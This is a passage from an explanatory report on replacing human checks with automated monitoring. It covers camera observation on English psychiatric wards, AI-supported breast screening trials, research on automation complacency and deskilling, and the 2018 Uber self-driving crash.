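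Whether a camera check counts as an observation affects whether patients can refuse it. In a statement that the nursing directors reprinted, the Camden and Islington trust wrote that the system "could be considered a required intervention as per standard observation practice", and that this made it hard to decide whether patients could opt out. A patient who refuses an optional camera still gets everything the rules require, but refusing a camera that is part of the required observation looks like refusing to be kept safe.

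Trusts' written procedures differed on whether cameras could replace observations by staff. North East London told staff that Oxevision, the camera system, was a "safety net" between mandated observations and did not replace them. East London uses the cameras only in seclusion rooms, where staff isolate patients who may harm others, and it also keeps its ordinary observation policy. Its director of nursing told the inquiry of an "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation", so the trust evidently thinks that staff may be tempted to rely on the cameras despite a written rule.

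The Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys procedure is harder to interpret. The trust says it does not replace any element of the ordinary observation procedure. But the trust also describes it as a guide to using the technology "to conduct patient observations", and lists less disturbance at night among the benefits, if the clinical team agrees and the patient's care plan provides for it. It isn't obvious how the camera would reduce disturbance if staff still went to the room every time. Perhaps the trust means only that staff no longer have to wake patients to take their pulse. But a tired nurse on a night shift could easily read the procedure as permission to stay at the desk.

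Oxford Health tells patients that staff can either go to the bedroom or check their "health, wellbeing and safety" by camera without going in. Patients can choose in-person checks only. The trust also limits camera checks to certain hours, which it displays on posters in the ward. With hypothetical hours of 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., a ward that checked a patient hourly could record 24 observations a day with only 16 visits to the room, and an auditor who counted only observations would not see the drop in visits.

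### What the ward studies measured

Supporters of the cameras cite published studies that report fewer assaults, falls and self-harm incidents. Two University of Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, reviewed 45 papers on the system and gave evidence to the Lampard Inquiry in July 2026. They discussed three studies in detail, all from one trust, Coventry and Warwickshire Partnership.

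| Study | Wards with the system | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ndebele and colleagues, 2022 | One men's psychiatric intensive care ward with 12 camera bedrooms | 12 months before and 12 months after, no control wards | Fewer assaults and fewer rapid tranquilizations (urgent sedation with drugs) |
| Wright and Singh | Two dementia wards | 12 months before and 22 months after, no control wards | Fewer falls at night and fewer trips to the emergency department; 71% fewer observation hours |
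| Ndebele and colleagues, 2024 | One women's and one men's ward | Before and after, with control wards | 44% less self-harm and 48% fewer ligature incidents in bedrooms, relative to control wards |

Most of the 44% relative reduction in bedroom self-harm may come from an unexplained rise on the control wards, which didn't have cameras. On the wards with Oxevision, bedroom self-harm fell by about 22% over the same period, which was not statistically significant. The study divided the change on the camera wards by the change on the control wards. If the camera wards ended at 78% of their earlier rate and the result was a relative rate of 56%, the rate on the control wards must have risen by about 39%.

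Comparing with control wards is reasonable because, if self-harm had been rising everywhere, a 22% fall on one ward would understate how well it did. Donnelly said the comparison would be much more persuasive with many wards on each side. With so few, a handful of unusually unwell patients could produce the whole rise on the control wards. The researchers also did not assign the cameras at random, so the wards may have differed from the start. In a published critique, Chua and colleagues argued that setting a fall on one ward against a rise on another exaggerates the effect, and Christodoulou called that a fair criticism.

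The 71% reduction is the figure most relevant to cutting human checks. It refers to enhanced one-to-one observation, in which a member of staff stays with a single patient. Wright and Singh did not analyze the reduction further because the trust changed a policy while they were collecting their data, so it is unclear how much of it came from the cameras.

Even if the cameras caused the entire drop in observation hours, that drop shows only how far the trust cut the human check. To judge whether the cut was safe, we would need to know what happened to the patients. Falls went down, which is encouraging, but the study counted only falls in bedrooms at night, where the cameras were. If patients fell more often in corridors or during the day because fewer staff were with them, those falls would not appear in the results. Railroads' figures on track geometry have the same limitation.

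A larger analysis combined incident data from six trusts. Kekic and colleagues first published it in 2023, but the journal retracted it because some authors had not declared in the conflict-of-interest section that they worked for Oxehealth. They had named the company as their employer elsewhere in the paper, but the reviewers did not know this because the journal hides authors' affiliations from them. Kekic disagreed with the retraction, and an extended version appeared in 2026. Combining studies can reveal an effect too small for any one of them to show, although Christodoulou cautioned that this works only if the studies are similar enough. Four out of five safety measures had no statistically significant association, according to the title of a critique listed by the campaign group Stop Oxevision.

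Oxehealth employees also took part in both studies by Ndebele and colleagues. Donnelly stressed that this was not an accusation, since drug companies often work on trials of their own products. But those trials have safeguards, such as publishing the analysis plan in advance and not telling the analyst which group received the treatment.

Overall, Donnelly and Christodoulou found "only limited and cautious support" for Oxevision, and no strong independent evidence that it improves safety or is cost-effective. They knew of no randomized trial of it on mental health wards, although they thought one was possible. Donnelly noted that anyone designing a trial would have to consider whether camera checks would replace in-person checks. This matters because a trial that kept every in-person check could not show what happens on a ward where staff visit rooms less often.

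The financial case is similarly incomplete, because doubts about the ward studies carry over to any savings calculated from them. Even so, Edwards reports in *Mental health services in Essex*, a newsletter on the hearings, that the two statisticians thought the system would most likely save money by reducing one-to-one observation, mainly by temporary staff. This is consistent with their finding on cost-effectiveness, because fewer staff hours cost less whether or not patients are as safe, while a system is cost-effective only if the savings and benefits outweigh any harm.

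### Deaths and what the investigations found

Several patients have died in rooms with the camera system, and families and campaigners blame staff for relying on it instead of human checks. The official findings are narrower and differ from case to case.

Morgan-Rose Hart was a patient of Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust on Chelmer Ward. *Lack of Mental Health Care Contributing to an Increase In Patient Deaths*, an article by the law firm Nelsons, reports that an inquest jury found that a ligature caused her fatal injuries and that neglect contributed. Staff had reduced her observations from constant to hourly. They then missed observations and falsified the records. They also failed to remove items that put her at risk.

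After the inquest, the coroner sent the trust a report on preventing future deaths, which coroners write when they think a danger remains. Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of Future Deaths report* (2023) reproduces the main concerns. The coroner wrote that the observation sheets should have alerted the trust that some staff might be replacing face-to-face checks with Oxevision, and that this was still a concern. The coroner did not find that anyone had used the camera in place of a particular visit to Hart, or that doing so caused her death.

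The coroner also criticized senior nurses for signing off observation sheets that recorded no therapeutic engagement, so the comparison isn't simply between cameras and attentive nurses. A camera reading is less useful than a proper visit but much more useful than a false record of one. If the required checks are often missing or false, a trust could reasonably argue that readings it can audit would be an improvement. But it could have those readings and keep the visits, and the trust in Hart's case still had false records after it installed cameras.

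Inspectors made a more direct finding about a death in a safety room at St Charles Hospital in west London in March 2023. Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?* reports their finding that staff had relied on Oxevision while it was switched off, and had done too little to engage with the patient or keep watch themselves. This is the clearest case on record of monitoring failing as a substitute for staff checks, because the monitor could detect nothing. In the published passage, the inspectors did not say that a proper check would have saved the patient. Central and North West London, the trust responsible, said that three people had lost their jobs over the death and that the technology was never meant to replace care from staff.

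Other families describe alerts that staff did not act on. Elise Sebastian died in 2021, aged 16. A lawyer for her family told the Press Association that staff had muted alerts and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. Sophie Alderman died in an Essex hospital in August 2022, aged 27. Her mother told the inquiry that the camera was unsafe and had contributed to her daughter's paranoia. She has also spoken of an alert that no one answered. These are the families' accounts, not findings by the inquiry.

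If they are right, the failure differed somewhat from the one at St Charles. A muted alarm can leave a patient without help even on a ward that makes all its hourly visits, because the alarm is supposed to bring staff in between them. The danger increases if staff also visit less because they expect the alarm to warn them, which is a form of automation complacency. Peter Mant, counsel for more than 70 bereaved families, argued in October 2026 that staff had relied on remote monitoring in place of visits.

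The inquiry also heard that five patients monitored by Oxevision at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years. This doesn't establish that the system caused the deaths, as EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* points out. To judge whether it did, we would need to know how many patients the cameras monitored, how ill they were, and how many similar patients died without camera monitoring.

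The company's main figure has the same problem. Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, told the inquiry that the system had supported staff in 1,774 incidents in which patients could otherwise have come to serious harm. Some of those alerts may well have saved lives, and Cozens gave the example of falls on a dementia ward, but nobody knows how many of the incidents staff would have caught anyway. Alerts that bring a nurse to the room also don't justify doing the hourly check by camera.

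### Consent, sleep and the regulators' position

Some patients like the system. The nursing directors cite a report compiled by the company, which includes surveys where patients described feeling safer, sleeping better and having more privacy. A camera could feel more private than a person opening the door every hour, and someone who has slept badly for weeks may care a great deal about that difference. At Oxford Health, feedback from staff and patients was generally positive, although the trust's analysis of the benefits was limited in scope and it had lost access to some of its clinical records. By June 2026 the trust expected to have Oxevision on 25 of its 26 mental health wards.

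Other patients never had a real choice. One told Novara Media that she had "actively protested" but staff told her she had no choice (*NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech*, 2026). The Essex trust admitted to the inquiry that its staff had assumed patients' "implicit consent". In March 2026 the health service ombudsman ordered the trust to compensate a patient for failings over its use of the system, according to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). The trust considered pausing the system, then changed its policy to keep the camera off unless the patient gives informed consent.

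Consent rules still vary. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys generally turns the camera on for a patient's first 72 hours, and a patient who objects must wait for a clinical team to review the decision. Oxford Health asks first but can override a refusal if the patient lacks the capacity to decide and staff think the camera is in their best interests. If a ward counts camera readings as observations, these rules also affect how often a nurse visits. A patient who agrees to the camera may also be agreeing to fewer visits, and should know that. Oxford Health's leaflet makes this reasonably clear.

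The North East London trust went furthest in reversing its use of cameras. In 2025, before deciding on a new four-year contract, it asked an internal team to review the camera system, Oxevision. The team found insufficient evidence that Oxevision achieved its aims, little evidence that patients had given free and informed consent, and significant safety concerns. It recommended removing the cameras from all bedrooms and phasing them out elsewhere. The trust has since stopped using them on most wards but kept them in seclusion rooms and emergency assessment suites.

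It makes sense to treat seclusion rooms differently, because staff may be unable to take a patient's pulse there safely, or the patient may refuse. South London and Maudsley used the system partly for this purpose, in addition to nurses' own observations, and reported no problems before it stopped using seclusion rooms in 2022. Without the camera, there would often be no reading at all in these cases, whereas a nurse could usually check a patient in an ordinary bedroom at night in person.

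The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health care in England, has not said whether a camera reading can count as a required observation. In August 2025 the CQC's *Brief guide* told its inspectors that trusts should not use the technology "with the objective of reducing staffing numbers", and that staff should be able to show that they are safely meeting patients' needs for in-person care. The CQC accepts that one intended use is to take vital signs without disturbing sleep, but it lists reduced in-person care as a risk. It also refers clinicians to principles from NHS England, which oversees the health service, for deciding whether a technology is appropriate, effective and the least restrictive option.

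A camera check can count where a trust's own policy allows it, and the CQC guide doesn't settle whether it should. The guide's test on staffing depends on the trust's purpose, which is hard to prove. A trust could move its night checks to the camera to protect patients' sleep, later find that it needs fewer night staff, and truthfully say that it never aimed to save staff. An inspector could still ask whether patients were getting enough care in person, but the guide doesn't require trusts to report how many observations they make by camera. Without figures like those that US railroads must file on their reduced visits, neither the regulator nor bereaved families can easily find out how much human checking has stopped.

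The Lampard Inquiry could change this before its final report. Its chair has said she would make interim recommendations on issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026). At a hearing on October 20, 2026, lawyers for the families asked her to recommend suspending Oxevision on psychiatric wards across England.

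Asking each patient for consent also creates a practical difficulty, because it leaves a ward using the system in some bedrooms and not others. The nursing directors advised against such a mix in 2022 because staff would have to follow different procedures at the same time. On a ward that counts camera readings as observations, the night nurse has to remember which patients agreed to the camera and which still need to be checked in person.

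## When has the evidence supported cutting a human check?

The evidence supports cutting most second readings of mammograms fairly well, at least in a breast screening program like Sweden's. Swedish researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI sent most mammograms to only one. The evidence for inspecting railroad track less often is thin, and the statisticians who advised the Lampard Inquiry knew of no randomized trial of cameras on psychiatric wards.

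### What a second reader adds

In double reading, two trained readers examine each mammogram, usually independently. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, they discuss the case or a third reader decides.

Countries differ on whether breast cancer screening requires two human readers. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, report that the UK's national program mandates two, while the United States mostly uses one. Germany's national program also requires two. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* give double reading only a conditional recommendation.

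Swedish law makes breast screening free, according to *Screening för bröstcancer* (2023), a recommendation from Socialstyrelsen, the national health board. But the country had no national care program for breast screening that year (Socialstyrelsen, *Översyn av rekommendation om screening för bröstcancer*, 2023). Double reading in Sweden therefore seems to be a professional standard, which a regional health authority can depart from without a waiver.

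The second reader adds less than one might expect. In older studies that the European Commission (2019) pooled, single reading found 75% of cancers and double reading found 83%. Two readers who each caught 75%, and whose misses were independent, would together catch about 94%. The two readers must often miss the same cancers, although some cancers that one reader flagged are also dismissed when disagreements are discussed. Double reading found 37 more cancers per 100,000 mammograms, or one for about every 2,700 additional readings. The Commission's panel split 10 to 9 on whether the benefits were small or moderate. The studies behind the accuracy figures used film, which most European programs have since replaced with digital images.

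### The Swedish trial

The trial, called MASAI, enrolled women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

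The radiologists could see the score. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but they were told to look at the scan first and turn the marks on at the end. For roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, they were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

About 7% of scans scored 10. The software failed to score another 0.7%, which went back to ordinary double reading. About 92% of the women in the AI group therefore had one reader instead of two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancer results a year later.

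| Outcome | AI group (53,043 women) | Two readers, no AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Readings fell by 44%, while the number of cancers found at screening rose by 29%. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group had 83 more recalls, 76 of which were for women who had cancer.

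### Why interval cancers test the cut

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Usually she has noticed symptoms, so the cancer is counted whether or not a reader or the software flagged anything. These cancers also tend to be more aggressive, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

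The number of cancers found at screening is a weaker test. It can rise because a program finds more slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone, and it leaves out the cancers that both the reader and the software missed. Railroads' counts of track geometry defects have a similar weakness.

In MASAI, the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new system if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. Lund University announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", which overstates it, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

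In the older studies, interval cancers were about 28% more common with single reading than with double reading (220 per 100,000 mammograms against 172). MASAI ruled out a 20% increase, with an upper limit of 18%, so the Swedish program probably did not lose everything the second reader had contributed. This comparison is rough because the older estimate is quite uncertain.

The 20% margin is also looser than it sounds, because no reader could have caught most interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 31% of the scans. If the Swedish share is similar, an 18% increase in all interval cancers could mean an increase of nearly 60% in those a reader might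 have caught. The 18% increase is the pessimistic end of the range, and the best estimate is still a decrease.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so its higher sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Many of the other 65 or so would presumably have been found at a later screening. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most associated with overdiagnosis, which is reassuring. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out, MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

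### Why this case is stronger than the others

Mammography software examines the same image as the radiologist, so it can in principle detect nearly anything a second reader could see, whereas a track geometry system can't detect a rotten tie. Its coverage is still incomplete. Radiologists recalled 169 women in the AI group because of symptoms they had reported, which may not show up on the scan. Those recalls still happened because a radiologist read every scan, and the control group had a similar number (180). Screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers in the AI group and 40 in the control group. These cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, although the difference may well be due to chance.

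The trial also kept two readers for the scans that the AI gave its top score, where a second reader was most likely to matter. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports on what appears to be the same product. The version with the same number as the one used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. If the Swedish figure was similar, the scans read by only one person contained about an eighth of the cancers that screening could find.

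The control group kept the full check throughout, so a change in the women's health or in the equipment would have affected both groups. The sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. They knew which group they were reading, which could have influenced them, but they did not simply obey the software, since they recalled only 39% of the women whose scans it had put in the highest risk category. Swedish cancer organizations and the government paid for the trial, whereas employees of the camera company had taken part in several of the ward studies.

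MASAI compared the substitute with the old arrangement, and the substitute did at least as well. It didn't measure how many more cancers the program would have found by adding the AI and keeping both readers, because no group had that arrangement. It also tested two changes together, dropping the second reader and giving the remaining one the software's help. If a hospital used the scores to drop the second reader but didn't show the first one the scores and marks, it would be making a cut that this trial didn't test.

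### Results outside Sweden

The largest study of AI with two readers is PRAIM, published in January 2025 as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites and was observational, so differences between the groups may have affected the results. Two radiologists still read every scan. The software tagged some scans as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist cleared a scan it had classified as suspicious. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women in both groups.

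The study's leader, Alexander Katalinic, told the trade publication AuntMinnieEurope that PRAIM and MASAI together justify giving up double reading when AI is in use. PRAIM offers little support for that, because its German sites kept the second reader. It is evidence for adding AI to double reading. Even so, the human check may have become lighter. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. Suspicious scans need more time, which explains some of the gap, but a program could lose part of the human check this way while still recording two readings.

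In British breast screening, a large predicted gain in cancer detection mostly disappeared once people had to act on the AI's findings. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software on past scans from 115,973 women and found that detection rose by about 18% to 20% when they simulated replacing the second reader with it. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, then tested the same software on scans from 45,602 women at two London centers, with 22 real readers working in pairs to settle disputed cases. Detection was 7.8 per 1,000 with AI and 7.6 with two human readers, not a significant difference.

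With AI as the second reader, either the software or the first human reader had flagged about a third of the cancers that doctors later diagnosed between screenings or at the next round, compared with about one in seven for two human readers. The pairs overruled most of those flags. In all, they rejected 93 correct AI recalls, 80 of them for cancers that the original screening had missed. Those rejections were often reasonable given what the pairs could see, because the software had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where researchers knew the cancer's location.

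This study still supported replacing the second reader with software, which did not make accuracy meaningfully worse and saved an estimated 40% of reading time. The saving would have been larger if the software had not increased the number of disputed cases, by 22% at one center and 142% at the other.

Kelly and colleagues also ran the software on new scans at 12 London sites, without affecting anyone's care. It flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, while the first human reader recalled about 4% to 5%. The team had set the software's threshold using scans from 2016, and by 2023 the scans or the women had changed enough to make that setting wrong. They noticed within about two weeks because recalls are common and easy to count. A rise in missed cancers would take far longer to notice.

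MASAI's 29% increase in detection also looks unusually large. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with about a million scans and found no overall difference in detection between AI-supported reading and ordinary double reading. Equal detection may be enough to justify dropping a reader, but a program shouldn't count on finding more cancers. Older software did worse. A radiologist told AuntMinnieEurope that computer-aided detection in Britain's CADET trials produced more false positives and no significant increase in cancers found.

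It is risky to apply MASAI's result elsewhere. Its readers were mostly experienced, and 11 of the 16 read more than 5,000 scans a year. Sweden recalls few women by international standards, and the trial used one make of mammography machine. The AI group's lead in detection grew from about 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% overall, perhaps because the radiologists came to trust the software. Enrollment lasted only 20 months, so the trial can't show whether that trust eventually turns into complacency, or whether radiologists lose skill after years of reading with AI.

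### What screening authorities have decided

Authorities have drawn different conclusions. In guidelines printed in July 2026, the European Commission suggests adding AI to double reading and advises against replacing double reading with a single reader and AI. It rates the certainty of the evidence for both as very low. MASAI's system falls between these options because it kept two readers for the highest-risk scans.

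Ten Italian medical societies have since addressed that middle option in non-binding guidelines. They recommend using AI to decide whether one or two radiologists read a scan, but advise against replacing the second radiologist with AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*.

The UK's National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, does not recommend AI for the national program, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. A British trial called EDITH will compare three ways of screening, with the aim of cutting the number of radiologists per scan from two to one. Germany still requires two radiologists, though work is under way to bring AI into its screening rules.

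Many Swedish regions had started introducing AI-supported mammography before MASAI's interval cancer results came out. In May 2025, eight months before those results, Sjödin (2025) listed at least six regions that planned to introduce it, including Skåne, where the trial took place. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, described this as "a rather low bar to get started".

A region that adopts the system also chooses how many scans keep a second reader. The 2026 review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the reduction in workload depends on the threshold the operator sets. The MASAI trial supports a setting at which about 7% of scans scored high enough for two readers. A region short of radiologists could change the threshold to lower that to 3%, but it would then be relying on a trial that tested a smaller cut in second readings.

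## How well do people check once a monitor is watching too?

The Swedish trial did not settle whether radiologists become complacent when they work with software. Psychologists have studied this concern for decades in control rooms, cockpits and laboratories, and their experiments point to three separate effects. The first, automation complacency, is a lapse of attention. The second, automation bias, is an error of judgment in which people give too much weight to a machine's report, or to the absence of one. The third, the low-prevalence effect, is the tendency to miss things that rarely turn up. It occurs even without a machine, but a good monitor can make it worse.

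### Attention goes where it seems needed

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Now and then the system failed to correct a fault, and the volunteer had to notice and step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and kept switching between high and low for others. Volunteers with the constant system caught about a third of its failures, while those with the variable system caught about four-fifths.

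When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. When they had other work too, they focused on that, unless the automation failed often enough to keep them wary.

This is a fairly sensible way to divide attention, which may be why it is hard to train away. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

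A night nurse who has to watch a camera screen, do paperwork and look after a ward full of patients is in much the same position as those volunteers. A radiologist who only reads scans has fewer competing tasks, so the simulator results may overstate the danger in breast screening.

### When silence counts as evidence

Automation bias leads people to act on false alarms or to overlook real problems because no alarm sounded. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent either error. They also found that both individuals and teams make these errors, so adding a second person may not prevent them.

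A monitor's silence can be evidence that nothing is wrong. If a monitor catches 90% of a certain kind of fault, a fault of that kind is about ten times less likely when the monitor is quiet. But it is a mistake to extend this confidence to hazards the monitor can't detect. A track geometry system doesn't detect rotten ties, so its silence gives no information about them. Similarly, if a ward's cameras don't send alerts about breathing, a night without alerts is very weak evidence that every patient is well.

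Experienced people don't always defer to software. Readers in the Swedish and London screening studies often overruled it, but in those cases it had flagged a particular finding for them to judge. Deference is harder to see when the software flags nothing, because if the radiologist also passes the scan, there is no disagreement to study.

### Rare hazards are easier to miss

In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

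Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part but could not tell which cases were planted. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 scans in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during ordinary screening, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

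The two readings differed in setting as well as in how common cancer was, since one took place in the clinic and the other in an experimental session. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated when the patients appeared to be real, which would make the gap harder to attribute to the setting. Some of the improvement in the session may also have come from readers being more willing to call a scan suspicious. The false alarm rate was 27% in the session and 20% in the clinic, though the difference was not statistically significant.

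A monitor that removes hazards before a person sees them makes hazards rarer among the items the person checks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are hazardous and a monitor removes 90 of them. The person then checks 910 items, of which about 1% are hazardous instead of 10%. The results below use Wolfe's miss rates and assume that the person finds the hazards the monitor missed as easily as any others.

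| Arrangement | Hazards missed | Items the person checks for each hazard they catch |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 16 | 12 |
| Monitor, then person | 3 | 130 |
| Monitor alone | 10 | none |

Although the person's miss rate nearly doubles, dropping the person would more than triple the number of missed hazards. A manager could still easily conclude that the person is wasting their time, because they check 130 items to find one hazard. The person adds less if they tend to miss the same hazards as the monitor. In the extreme case, they would catch none of the remaining ten hazards.

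Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. The usual explanations are that people stop searching sooner or dismiss what they see more readily. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

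Searching for letters at home for £12 is very different from reading mammograms, and the result depends on participants' own reports of whether their minds had wandered. Still, people whose minds had wandered took longer to answer that no target was there. An institution that judges the quality of a check by the minutes spent on it may therefore be counting some time as careful checking when the checker wasn't paying attention.

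### The tasks that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why these problems are hard to avoid. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can, then leave people the tasks they can't automate. In a highly automated plant, those tasks are watching for rare failures and taking over when one happens.

Drawing on older experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm should do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm isn't working. At St Charles Hospital in London, for example, staff relied on a camera system that was switched off.

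The second task takes more skill than ordinary operation because something unusual has gone wrong, but the operator has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

A company installs a computer because it can weigh more information faster than a person can, then asks a person to check that its decisions are correct. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

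Bainbridge's argument applies best to people who supervise a machine. An inspector who walks the track looks directly at the ties and switches, and can find a cracked joint bar without understanding the geometry system. That inspector can still become complacent, but the task is not impossible. If the railroad moves the inspector to a desk to review the system's reports, the check becomes much more like the one Bainbridge described.

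*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same argument about AI agents, that people find it harder to intervene reliably as the agents become more capable. Some experiments are more encouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites work by Shao and colleagues in which collaboration between people and an agent improved performance for both real and simulated users. But helping an agent finish a task is different from catching a rare dangerous action. A study of 1,053 testers approving commands comes closer to testing how well people catch such actions.

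### What happens to skill

Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence that medical AI erodes skill, published in 2025 by Budzyń and colleagues. It covered 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at four Polish centers. One aim of a colonoscopy is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in more of their patients reduce those patients' risk of later bowel cancer and death, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

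The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, and it had no comparison group of doctors who carried on without AI. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the season or some other change at the centers may have contributed to the drop. The link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Three months is also a surprisingly short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. The drop could instead reflect a change of habit, such as waiting for the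 software to mark something, which might be easier to reverse.

People who learn with AI from the start may fare differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than trainees taught conventionally. The study followed only six doctors, so this is a hint at most.

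The drop in Poland was about 21% in relative terms. If the same drop occurred in the invented track example, it would more than cancel the gain from adding the monitor to two full visits. But there is no particular reason to expect a drop of that size among track inspectors, who don't look at the geometry system's output while they inspect.

### The second operator in Uber's test cars

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

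Until the previous autumn, Uber had required two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The other, the "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and it told investigators that the switch to one person per car let it run more test cars.

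No law required the second operator, so Uber could drop its own two-person rule without asking anybody. Arizona required only that someone, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary, and companies did not have to apply for permission to test. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

The tablet made the tagger's listed task easier, but it could not replace a second person in the car. The NTSB pointed out that a second person could spot a hazard and act on it, and that their presence reminded the driver to do the job. Uber also encouraged operators to report each other's violations, which is difficult when they ride in separate cars.

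On the night of the crash, the driver was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the car could no longer stop in time within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the driver to act. She looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

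Uber had removed a human safeguard, and its software also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever the car drove itself. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements.

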